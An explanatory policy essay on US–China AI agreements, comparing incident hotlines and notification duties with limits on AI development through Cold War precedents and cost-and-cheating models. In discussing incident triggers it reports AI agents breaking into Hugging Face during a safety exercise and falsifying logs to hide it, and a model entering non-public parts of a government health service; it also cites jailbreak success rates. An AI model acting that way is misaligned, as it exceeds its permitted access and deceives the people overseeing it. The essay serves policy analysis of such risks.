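# AI agreements without verification: hotlines and notifications compared with limits on AI development

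## Two kinds of agreement, and what the United States and China have agreed on AI

Rival states make two broad kinds of agreement about dangerous technology. Some are promises to talk, give warning or behave predictably, like the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. Others are promises to limit a technology or give it up. The usual view is that promises to talk need no inspection because each side gains by keeping them, while limits do need it because each side gains by cheating. In 2026 the United States and China began to make agreements on artificial intelligence, starting with promises to talk. Observers disagree about whether this is the right place to start and how far it can go. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency arrives. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings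 Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whose view VOA also reports, suspects that the little the two governments have agreed on may already be close to the most their relationship can bear. For people who fear the AI systems themselves more than a misunderstanding about them, a hotline does not address the main problem.

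### Terms from the Cold War

A risk-reduction agreement commits its parties to communicate, warn each other or behave predictably, so that an accident or a misreading does not grow into a conflict. It does not limit their capabilities. The 1963 hotline, for example, linked Washington and Moscow by teletype but did not reduce either side's missiles. Many of these agreements are also confidence-building measures, which are steps to reduce mistrust, often by exchanging information.

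An arms limitation agreement caps, bans or reduces a capability that a state would otherwise build. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for instance, limited each superpower to missile defences at two sites, with at most a hundred interceptors at each.

Verification means gathering evidence about another party's conduct and judging whether that party is keeping its commitments. For example, in 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States then had to judge whether the ABM Treaty allowed a radar of that type in that place, and concluded that it did not. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989.

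Those satellites are an example of national technical means, the satellites, sensors and other remote methods a state uses to monitor another without entering its territory. Under the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, each side counted the other's missile silos from orbit. In on-site inspections, a state sends people into the other's territory. After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took effect in 1988, American inspectors continuously monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

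An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it without outside punishment. A stricter test, and a more useful one here, is whether a party would keep the agreement even if nobody could see a breach. One clause of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement passes easily because it committed each superpower to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its own nuclear weapons. The United States had its own reasons to put locks on its warheads, even though no Soviet inspector checked them. A duty to tell a rival about one's own accident may not pass this test as easily.

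The US–Soviet agreements below are the usual precedents in arguments about AI.

| Date | Agreement | What it asked of each side | How each side checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1963 | Hotline agreement | Keep a direct teletype link open between the two governments for emergencies | No verification; operators exchanged regular test messages |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty (with Britain) | Hold no nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | National technical means; no inspection |
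| September 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | Guard its own weapons against accidental or unauthorised use; warn the other at once of an unexplained nuclear incident that could risk war; announce missile launches that leave its territory towards the other | No verification |
| May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Keep warships and aircraft from dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks on the other's ships | No inspection; the navies exchanged information on incidents and met for yearly reviews |
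| May 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement and ABM Treaty | Freeze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years; restrict missile defences | National technical means, with a promise not to interfere with them; a standing commission for complaints |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | Destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Exchanges of data, national technical means and on-site inspection |
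| May 1988 | Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement | Give at least 24 hours' notice of each launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile | No inspection; each side's early-warning sensors could see launches |

The agreements in the table only partly fit the usual view. The four risk-reduction agreements had no inspectors, but neither did the test ban or the 1972 limits on missiles and defences, which relied on satellites and other remote sensors for verification. Only the INF Treaty, among the agreements in this table, put inspectors on the other side's soil. The claim that limits need inspection is therefore stronger than the claim that they need verification. The difference could matter a good deal for AI, because a satellite may not be able to show as much about a computer program as it can about a missile silo.

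### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official US–Chinese talks on AI began in May 2024 in Geneva. Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts led by White House special assistant Tarun Chhabra and State Department official Seth Center, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials.

In November of that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to the new round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached up to then. The affirmation included no procedure for checking it. It also did not reduce either country's weapons or computers, so it is much closer to risk reduction than to arms limitation.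 Asia Society adds that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

More than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the next official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds the gap remarkable given how fast the technology moved. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition and need not wait for trust. In May 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to open an intergovernmental dialogue. Its first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

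The main agreement followed a few days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Each government published its own text, and the news site ChinaTechNews quoted the relevant lines of both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the same subjects, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a communication channel for "AI incidents".

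"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese text, however, uses the ordinary one. So far the disagreement seems to be about wording, but it could become one about scope if either government later claimed that the agreement covered only the most advanced systems.

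Neither text limits AI development, and the mood of the preceding weeks helps to explain why. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for tighter regulation of the most advanced AI and argued that it would require cooperation between the two countries. Trump dismissed the existential fears as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to give the United States the advantage. Both governments could accept a channel for incidents even though each suspected that restraint was a trick by the other.

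Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, and he confirmed the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He also warned against overestimating how far the two countries' interests coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), another ChinaTechNews piece, notes that the plan includes no commitment to slow AI development.

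Exchanging notes on how to test a model is still risk reduction. A shared rule about which tests a model must pass before release would be a different kind of agreement, because it could keep a product off the market. Gilad Abiri proposes moving in that direction in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"). He writes that the two governments, having agreed to talk about risks, should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

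Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On its face, this goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

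The evidence for it is thin, however. No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which is much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific restrictions on military systems, and that Washington has not explained what counts as enough human involvement. It is therefore unclear whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or whether somebody must confirm every strike.

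The answer determines what kind of agreement this is. If approval of the whole operation is enough, the understanding requires little that either army would object to. If a person must confirm each strike, it restricts a capability that at least one side may want. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to speed up military decisions and so act faster than their adversaries. An army with that aim would gain by breaking a strict rule in wartime, and its opponent would struggle to tell from outside whether an officer or a program had approved a given strike. Bessent's phrase fits both readings, and until the governments choose one, it is safer to treat the understanding as a shared position than as an arms limit.

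### After Shenzhen

It remains unconfirmed whether the November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way"), from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, reported that both sides had settled on the 27th and that preparations were under way within the trade negotiations. It names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the September session. On 24 November Caixin still described the exchange as due that month. The date rests on one newspaper's report, and even a confirmed date would be weaker evidence that the exchange took place than an account of the meeting.

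The trade setting gives the AI talks senior backing and regular meetings, but it also exposes them to changes in trade relations. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the détente. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

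Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the December summit of the G20, the group of large economies, in Miami. Preparations are more visible on military matters than on AI. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Defence officials discussed those subjects in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The memorandum was still unfinished when the *South China Morning Post* looked into it in November, and progress had been slow because officials in Washington disagreed, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). This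 suggests that even agreements without inspection can be slow to write.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The Cold War agreements were specific about practical details. An annex to the hotline agreement set the cable route, through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The 1971 agreement described the nuclear incidents that required a warning, and it required the party whose weapon was involved to try immediately to make it harmless or destroy it. The 1988 agreement specified how much notice to give and which offices would send it.

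The two governments have published nothing comparable for the AI incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

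Specialists have proposed different triggers. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that seriously harm people or the economy. He gives the example of an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

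Two incidents from 2026 show how the choice of trigger can affect which incidents get reported. In July, nearly 700 agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger would seem to cover that, although an American company's agents attacked an American platform and it is not clear what Beijing would do with the news. In June, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. Triolo's trigger would miss that incident because the target was in neither country, and Chan's probably would too, since OpenAI reported no evidence of access to patients' records. But a government that wanted early notice of agents escaping control would presumably want to hear about both incidents.

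Triolo points out that governments can only share what they know, so both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could the two governments agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson adds that if an incident affected nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should hear about it quickly.

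Nothing has been made public about what either side would have to do after an alert. The sender might have to shut the system down, hand over logs, or just state that no attack was intended. The receiver might have to hold off on retaliating while it checks. Handing over logs would help the receiver most but would also reveal the most about the sender's models, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, EconoTimes reports.

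## Why each side gains by keeping a hotline or notification agreement

Two governments can distrust each other completely and still both want to avoid a war that neither chose. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) used this fact to argue for military cooperation between enemies. He pointed out that a false alarm, a panic or a loss of control could start a war that would ruin both superpowers, so each had something to gain by helping the other avoid one. He wrote that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought open distrust might even help, because pretending to trust each other could keep two governments from seeing clearly what they both had to fear.

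A year later Schelling and Morton Halperin turned the idea into a definition of arms control that Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* describes as the most generally accepted. It covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Because the definition is based on purpose, a hotline counts as arms control just as a missile treaty does.

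But a shared fear of war is not enough by itself to make a government use a hotline. The superpowers also shared an interest in spending less on missiles, and they kept building them. Hotlines differ from arms limits in what a single government gains or loses when it has something awkward to report, or when it could secretly build a weapon.

### When it pays to report an accident

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, in the South China Sea. The Chinese military may see the craft but cannot tell that nobody ordered it there. Washington may then want to tell Beijing that the craft's actions are unintended.

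*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the think tank CNAS, gives a reason to expect such cases. A human crew can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous system follows its programming, so it may do something no commander would have wanted even without malfunctioning.

Whether Washington should call can be written as a comparison of costs. Let p0 be the chance that the rival dangerously misreads the event if it hears nothing, and p1 the chance that it does so after a warning. L is what the sender loses if the misreading happens, and D is the cost of disclosure, such as embarrassment or a secret given away. Silence has an expected cost of p0 × L. A warning costs p1 × L + D. The state therefore reports when

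(p0 − p1) × L > D.

Suppose, for illustration, that a clash over the stray craft would do the United States 1,000 units of harm and that admitting the fault would do 10. Suppose also that the chance of a clash is 5% without a warning and 1% with one. The expected harm is then 50 units if the United States stays silent and 20 if it gives a warning (10 from the remaining risk of a clash and 10 from the admission), so it calls. It would do so even if China could not check whether it had kept a promise to call.

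Now suppose that a convincing explanation would reveal how to jam the control link, which thousands of other American drones also use. If that raises D to 60, Washington loses 70 by giving the warning and still loses 50 by staying silent. It therefore stays silent, even though the danger of a clash has not changed.

The government might also send a vaguer message, saying only that the craft is not acting under orders. This could bring a loss of 5 and lower the chance of a clash to 2%, for a total loss of 25. In practice, governments often have to decide how much to say, and a government can keep a promise to notify while leaving out most of what the other side would like to know.

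The value of p0 depends heavily on whether the rival would notice anything. If an accident happens in a closed building and has no effects outside it, the rival has nothing to misread, and even a small D makes silence the better choice. The argument for hotlines is strongest when the rival can see an event but cannot explain it.

A warning also has to reach the people who might make the mistake. In January 1995, Russia's early-warning system misidentified a research rocket launched off the Norwegian coast as an American submarine-launched missile. Bidgood (2019) recounts in *Risky Business* that this reportedly triggered Russia's procedures for responding to a nuclear attack before President Boris Yeltsin decided against retaliation. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, so p1, in the terms used above, was hardly lower than p0.

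### What the 1971 agreement asked for

The Accidents Measures Agreement came out of the same talks as the first limits on strategic arms. According to the historical note in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), early discussions showed that both sides worried about accidental war, so the delegations set up a working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident. A second group worked on improving the hotline. The governments signed both resulting agreements eight months before they signed the arms limits.

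Article 2 requires each side to warn the other at once of an unexplained nuclear incident, including the worst case, a possible detonation. If a Soviet warhead went off by accident, American sensors might well detect the explosion, and Washington would have to decide within minutes whether an attack had begun. Moscow would gain enormously by explaining first, because the humiliation of disclosure is small next to what it could lose if Washington mistook the accident for an attack.

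The article applies only where there is a risk of war, so the duty covers only cases where L is very large. A state would not have to report a damaged bomb that alarmed nobody abroad. The state also has a duty to disarm or destroy the weapon. Any government would want to do this for its own sake, and doing it where the other side can see also makes the warning easier to believe. A state planning an attack could claim that a launch was an accident, but it would be less willing to destroy the missile in flight.

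Article 3 requires a party to notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it finds signs of interference with those systems or their communications, again only where this could create a risk of war. Any mistake here would likely be made by the party sending the notice. If Soviet radar operators saw objects they could not identify, Moscow would gain by asking Washington, which might be able to explain them before Moscow acted on a false alarm.

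This is the hardest of the notification clauses to call self-enforcing, because sending a message can harm the sender much more here than under Article 2. A government that reports that a radar has gone blind shows its rival where its defences have a gap. If the rival caused the interference on purpose, the report also confirms that it worked. A government would probably still ask in a quiet year, but in a crisis, when it most needed an answer, it might keep the weakness to itself.

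Article 4, which covers announcing missile launches towards the other side, is the easiest case. The other side's sensors have a good chance of detecting such a launch anyway, so the notice reveals little beyond the timing. The launching state avoids setting off an alarm with its own test, without giving up the test or the missile.

Article 5 covers all other unexplained nuclear incidents. The parties undertake to act in ways that reduce the chance of misinterpretation, but each "may" inform the other or ask for information when "in its view" this is warranted, so staying silent would not clearly break that clause. The drafters left the decision to each party where they could not be sure that it would gain by speaking. Article 1 gives similar discretion, since each side improves its safeguards "as it deems necessary".

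Articles 6 and 7 are about procedure. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline, since neither side gains by sending a warning over a line the other is not watching. The parties also consult on problems and possible amendments "as mutually agreed".

The clauses require little that a prudent government would refuse to do in the situations they describe, which helps explain why such agreements are politically attractive. Bidgood thought the new measures proposed for the United States and Russia might appeal in Washington because they would constrain military flexibility so little.

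### What a written agreement adds

If both governments would send the warning anyway, they may not need an agreement. The political scientist Arthur Stein raises this problem in *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice* (1990). He argues that when each state gets the result it most wants by acting alone, there is no conflict and no reason for an international regime, meaning an arrangement for making decisions jointly. Disaster relief is one of his examples. On this view, a hotline agreement would be unnecessary, or useless if a state preferred silence.

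Two sides that both want to communicate can still fail if they have prepared for it differently. The receiver of a warning has to be listening, recognise the message as official and understand what kind of event it describes. Staffing a telephone all night in Beijing is useless if the Americans plan to call the embassy.

Stein distinguishes situations in which states all want to avoid the same outcome from those in which they share an interest but each is tempted to cheat. The first kind requires what he calls coordination, which he regards as self-enforcing. For example, drivers who want to avoid a collision need to agree on a side of the road, and once they have, nobody gains by switching. The second kind requires what he calls collaboration, with ways to watch for cheating and ensure compliance. A hotline agreement is mostly coordination, while a limit on weapons requires collaboration.

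Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thinks this division is too neat. Almost every agreement could take several forms, and the parties usually have to bargain because they disagree about which is best. Once they have agreed, most parties are also somewhat tempted to break the terms. He allows that a very few agreements, such as air traffic control guidelines, may be largely self-enforcing.

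His objection applies to the AI incident channel. The United States and China may both prefer some channel to none but disagree about which incidents to report and how much to reveal. In Fearon's model, each side holds out for its preferred version, for longer when the agreement will matter for many years and for less time when the competing versions are nearly the same. So an agreement that would be easy to keep can still take a long time to negotiate, especially if one country would have to report many more accidents than the other.

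### Where the incentive to report runs out

The reporting condition includes only the sender's loss, but a clash would hurt both countries. In the example of the jammable drone, the warning reduces the United States' expected loss from a clash by 40 units but causes it 60 units of other harm, so the United States will not send it. If the warning also reduced China's expected loss by 40, the combined benefit to the two countries would be 80, which is more than the 60 units of harm.

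If each country had such an accident about equally often, both would be better off under a rule of always reporting, but each would be tempted to stay silent about its own accidents. In that range of cases, a duty to notify has the same problem as a limit on weapons, even if both sides sincerely want to avoid accidental war. Each side would need some way to find out when the other had stayed silent.

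A government may also want its rival to stay nervous. If uncertainty about accidents makes foreign patrols keep their distance, reassuring the rival would weaken that effect, and D should include the loss. This may be one reason why, as Ruhl writes, China has ignored crisis lines, including during the 2023 balloon incident.

His proposals for AI divide along the same lines. He suggests an AI version of the 1971 agreement with clauses for announcing major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, as the original did for planned missile launches. The parallel with launches is weak for training runs. The other side can see a missile on radar and may mistake it for an attack, but a rival may not notice a training run inside a data centre, and then cannot misinterpret it. Announcing the run would also reveal progress in a technology over which the two countries compete, so p0 is low and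 D may be high. A state might still agree to announce its training runs if the other did the same, but each side would want to know that the other's list was complete.

A stray military drone is much closer to the cases the 1971 drafters had in mind, and so is another of Ruhl's scenarios. In that one, China learns that an advanced system built in a third country is behaving strangely and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China would not have to admit a failure of its own, although it might have to protect its source.

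### Why a limit gives each side a reason to cheat

The standard model for a limit is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states agree not to build a weapon, and each then decides whether to keep its word. A state gets its best payoff, T (temptation), if it builds while the other holds back. Its second-best payoff is R (reward), when both hold back, and its third is P (punishment), when both build. Its worst is S (the sucker's payoff), when it holds back while the other builds. So T > R > P > S.

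In a single round, each state does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore build and receive P, although both would prefer R, the payoff when neither builds. Secrecy makes this worse. Vaynman notes that states can often develop new capabilities in secret, and that a state that wrongly expects restraint from its rival may lose more from that mistake than it would have spent on arming.

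The agreement can still hold if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. Fearon gives the example of two rivals that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows it would lose its own if it attacked the other's. The threat works only if a state would lose more from the end of future cooperation than it would gain before the other side responds.

To put this in numbers, let δ be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one, and let k be the number of periods for which cheating goes unseen. Assume that once a state discovers cheating, both sides build forever. A state that keeps the agreement receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat receives T for k periods and P in every period after that, for a total of [T(1 − δ^k) + P × δ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

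δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, with a detection lag in place of k. He observes that if states could detect and answer a breach instantly, they would gain nothing in the short term by breaking the agreement, so enforcement would not be a problem.

For example, if T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ is 0.9 per quarter, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, detection must come within six quarters. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six quarters and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven.

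The time allowed for detection depends a good deal on the payoffs. If the temptation rises from 5 to 9, perhaps because the weapon turns out to be more useful than expected, detection must come within two quarters. So a monitoring system that was fast enough when the parties signed may later be too slow, even though it works as well as before.

Detection also deters a state only if it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh the gains, as Ikle argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He distinguished military measures that only restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. In the model, restoration means that both sides return to P, and harsher measures lower P. With P at −3 and the other numbers as before, the agreement could survive a detection lag of thirteen quarters.

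S matters a great deal to the potential victim, but it does not appear in the condition because the condition describes the state that might cheat. A government that could lose its independence while it waited for evidence of a breach may refuse to sign even if it thinks cheating unlikely. Stein similarly notes that states do sometimes disappear, and that a state that fears it might be next may have to choose between its safety and the largest gains.

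The model no longer gives either side a reason to comply if one successful breach wins permanently. Suppose the cheat gains so large a lead that the other side can never catch up or punish it. After the breach, the cheat receives a payoff W, greater than R, in every period. It then gets more than R both while it is hidden and afterwards, so cheating is better for every value of δ. A patient government is no safer a partner than an impatient one, because it also values the permanent advantage.

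This is the fear behind the term "breakout", which means breaking a limit and gaining a decisive advantage before the other party can respond. Suppose instead that a breach has only a one-in-four chance of winning permanently, with W at 5, and otherwise leads back to P. With the original numbers, the agreement holds if detection comes within three quarters instead of six. If the chance rises to one in two, the agreement fails even when detection takes only one quarter. Inspection could still help by catching the breach early enough to lower that chance.

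### Three meanings of "self-enforcing"

Writers use "self-enforcing" for at least three situations. In the first, a side would not benefit from a breach even if nobody saw it. In the second, the other side would see a breach at once. In the third, a side would benefit from a breach in the short run, but the other side would eventually discover it and respond.

The last of these is the usual meaning in economics. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes a deal with no outside judge. The parties decide for themselves whether a violation has occurred, and their only remedy is to end the agreement. Each party weighs the gain from cheating against the benefits it would lose.

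Schelling noted in 1960 that neither side had a right to inspect the other under the nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958, so neither could be sure that the other was not running small, easily disguised tests. He thought both had probably refrained from other tests, since each would resume if the other did. The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. The Soviet Union evidently preferred testing to restraint, even if the United States tested too.

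The table applies the three tests to commitments discussed above, plus a hypothetical cap on the training of AI models.

| Commitment | Would a breach pay if nobody saw it? | Would the other side see a breach quickly? | What would follow if it did? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard one's own warheads against accidents | No | Probably not | Little; the main penalty is the accident itself |
| Announce a missile launch towards the other side | Rarely | Probably; sensors can see the launch | An alarm, then a protest |
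| Report an accident that has no visible effects | Often, if disclosure is costly | No | A protest, if the truth came out later |
| Hold no nuclear tests | Yes, if testing brings a military advantage | Yes for large tests, less surely for small ones | The other side resumes testing |
| Cap the training of AI models | Yes, if larger models bring an advantage | Disputed | The other side drops the cap, unless it is already too late |

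When one state breaks a limit, the other can sensibly end the agreement and build the weapon it had given up. Ending a hotline agreement over a missed warning makes little sense. If China failed to report an incident and the United States cut the line in protest, the United States would lose its own protection against the next misunderstanding. It could complain, or reveal less in its messages, but the threat to stop talking altogether would be hard to believe. A hotline agreement therefore has to cover mainly events that each side would want to report anyway.

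## Risk reduction as a first step or as the whole agenda

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of incidents. Most American specialists who write about the agreement welcome it but disagree about what should come next. Some hope the talks will lead to closer cooperation, such as common ways of testing AI models. Others would go no further than talks, because they expect any binding limit to hold back only the country that complies with it.

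### Building a channel that can grow

When Ruhl made his proposal in June 2024, the two governments had just met in Geneva and had no channel for AI incidents. He wanted them to open a dedicated line or explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines, a leaders' hotline from 1998 and a military telephone link from 2008. He also wanted the AI version of the 1971 accidents agreement described above. He argued that prevention will sometimes fail, so governments also need a way to contain accidents. Starting with a hotline would also let them avoid delicate subjects such as American controls on chip exports.

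The September agreement provides the hotline but none of the clauses. The clause on announcing major training runs may now be harder to write. Ruhl noted that a 2023 executive order already required American companies to report such runs to the US government. The order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the government would need another way to learn which runs to announce.

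The most detailed plans come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue that borrows from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Officials would agree on what counts as an AI incident, routinely exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the governments would introduce the subgroups in phases. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

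The regular review meetings may be the most useful part. Inspectors cannot find out whether a government kept quiet about an accident, but a meeting at least lets the other side ask about anything it has since learned.

Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, concentrate on the notification line. They think the existing lines are too slow and lack people who could explain an AI failure. The military link, for example, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They would have civilians run the new line because political disputes tend to interrupt military contacts. On the American side, the State Department could run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Officials would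 use the line regularly between emergencies to keep it working.

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face might qualify, but the intrusion into the Australian health-statistics service probably would not. Elmgren and Koh would also keep accusations off the hotline and have governments use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state. That could be difficult, because in the first hours of an incident both governments may be unsure whether it is an attack.

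Reporting would be voluntary, so the plan would require nothing a government would want to cheat on, but a government could also stay silent whenever a report would be embarrassing. Elmgren and Koh accept this because they want a channel soon. They acknowledge that neither country has good domestic reporting of AI incidents, which Triolo considers a precondition, but they think waiting for it could take too long. They also worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral mechanisms. They answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both fear AI accidents about equally.

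In September, Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, made the case for a habit of talking. Steve Kelly had travelled to China shortly before the May summit to discuss the danger of humans losing control of AI. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) report in *Ahead of Beijing* that they found a basis there for structured dialogue. Their impression of their Chinese counterparts is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

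None of these proposals would cap AI development. They count as first steps because they can be expanded. Elmgren and Koh, for instance, want the channel to be designed so that it could later widen its scope, deepen coordination or add countries.

### Sharing how to test, but not what the tests find

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, the AI researchers Knight and Singer (2026) want the two governments to cooperate before there is anything to warn each other about, by finding dangerous abilities in models and guarding against them. A model released in either country can help a terrorist anywhere, so each country benefits when the other tests carefully. They cite American government research in which standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety controls) drew harmful answers from R1-0528, a 2025 model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, 94% of the time, compared with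 8% for comparable American models. Americans would also be safer if Chinese developers learned to close that gap.

Officials and scientists would discuss how to organise red teams, which are groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses. They would also discuss laboratory studies that measure whether people make a dangerous substance faster with an AI's help than with published literature alone. The two sides could compare security rules for such laboratories and agree on harmless substances to use in place of dangerous ones. They could also discuss external safeguards, such as content filters.

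Both sides would withhold the prompts that defeat a model's defences, the biological or chemical knowledge involved, and any safeguard that requires access to a model's inner workings. Knight and Singer compare this with the Cold War, when American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Method and content may be hard to keep separate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that also wants the two countries to share testing methods, concedes that learning to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning to build it. Its rule of thumb is to share techniques that help safety much more than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. The rule is sensible, but each government would have to estimate both effects before sharing anything,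 and their estimates could easily differ.

Knight and Singer hope for a common safety baseline like the standards Boeing and Airbus share while competing. They also describe how China tightened its rules on human gene editing after He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Foreign scientists and governments had pressed for higher standards, and China's rules now resemble Western ones, "at least on paper". The case shows that Beijing will sometimes adopt an outside standard without a treaty. But China gave up little by banning experiments that had embarrassed it, whereas strict tests could delay its most valuable AI products.

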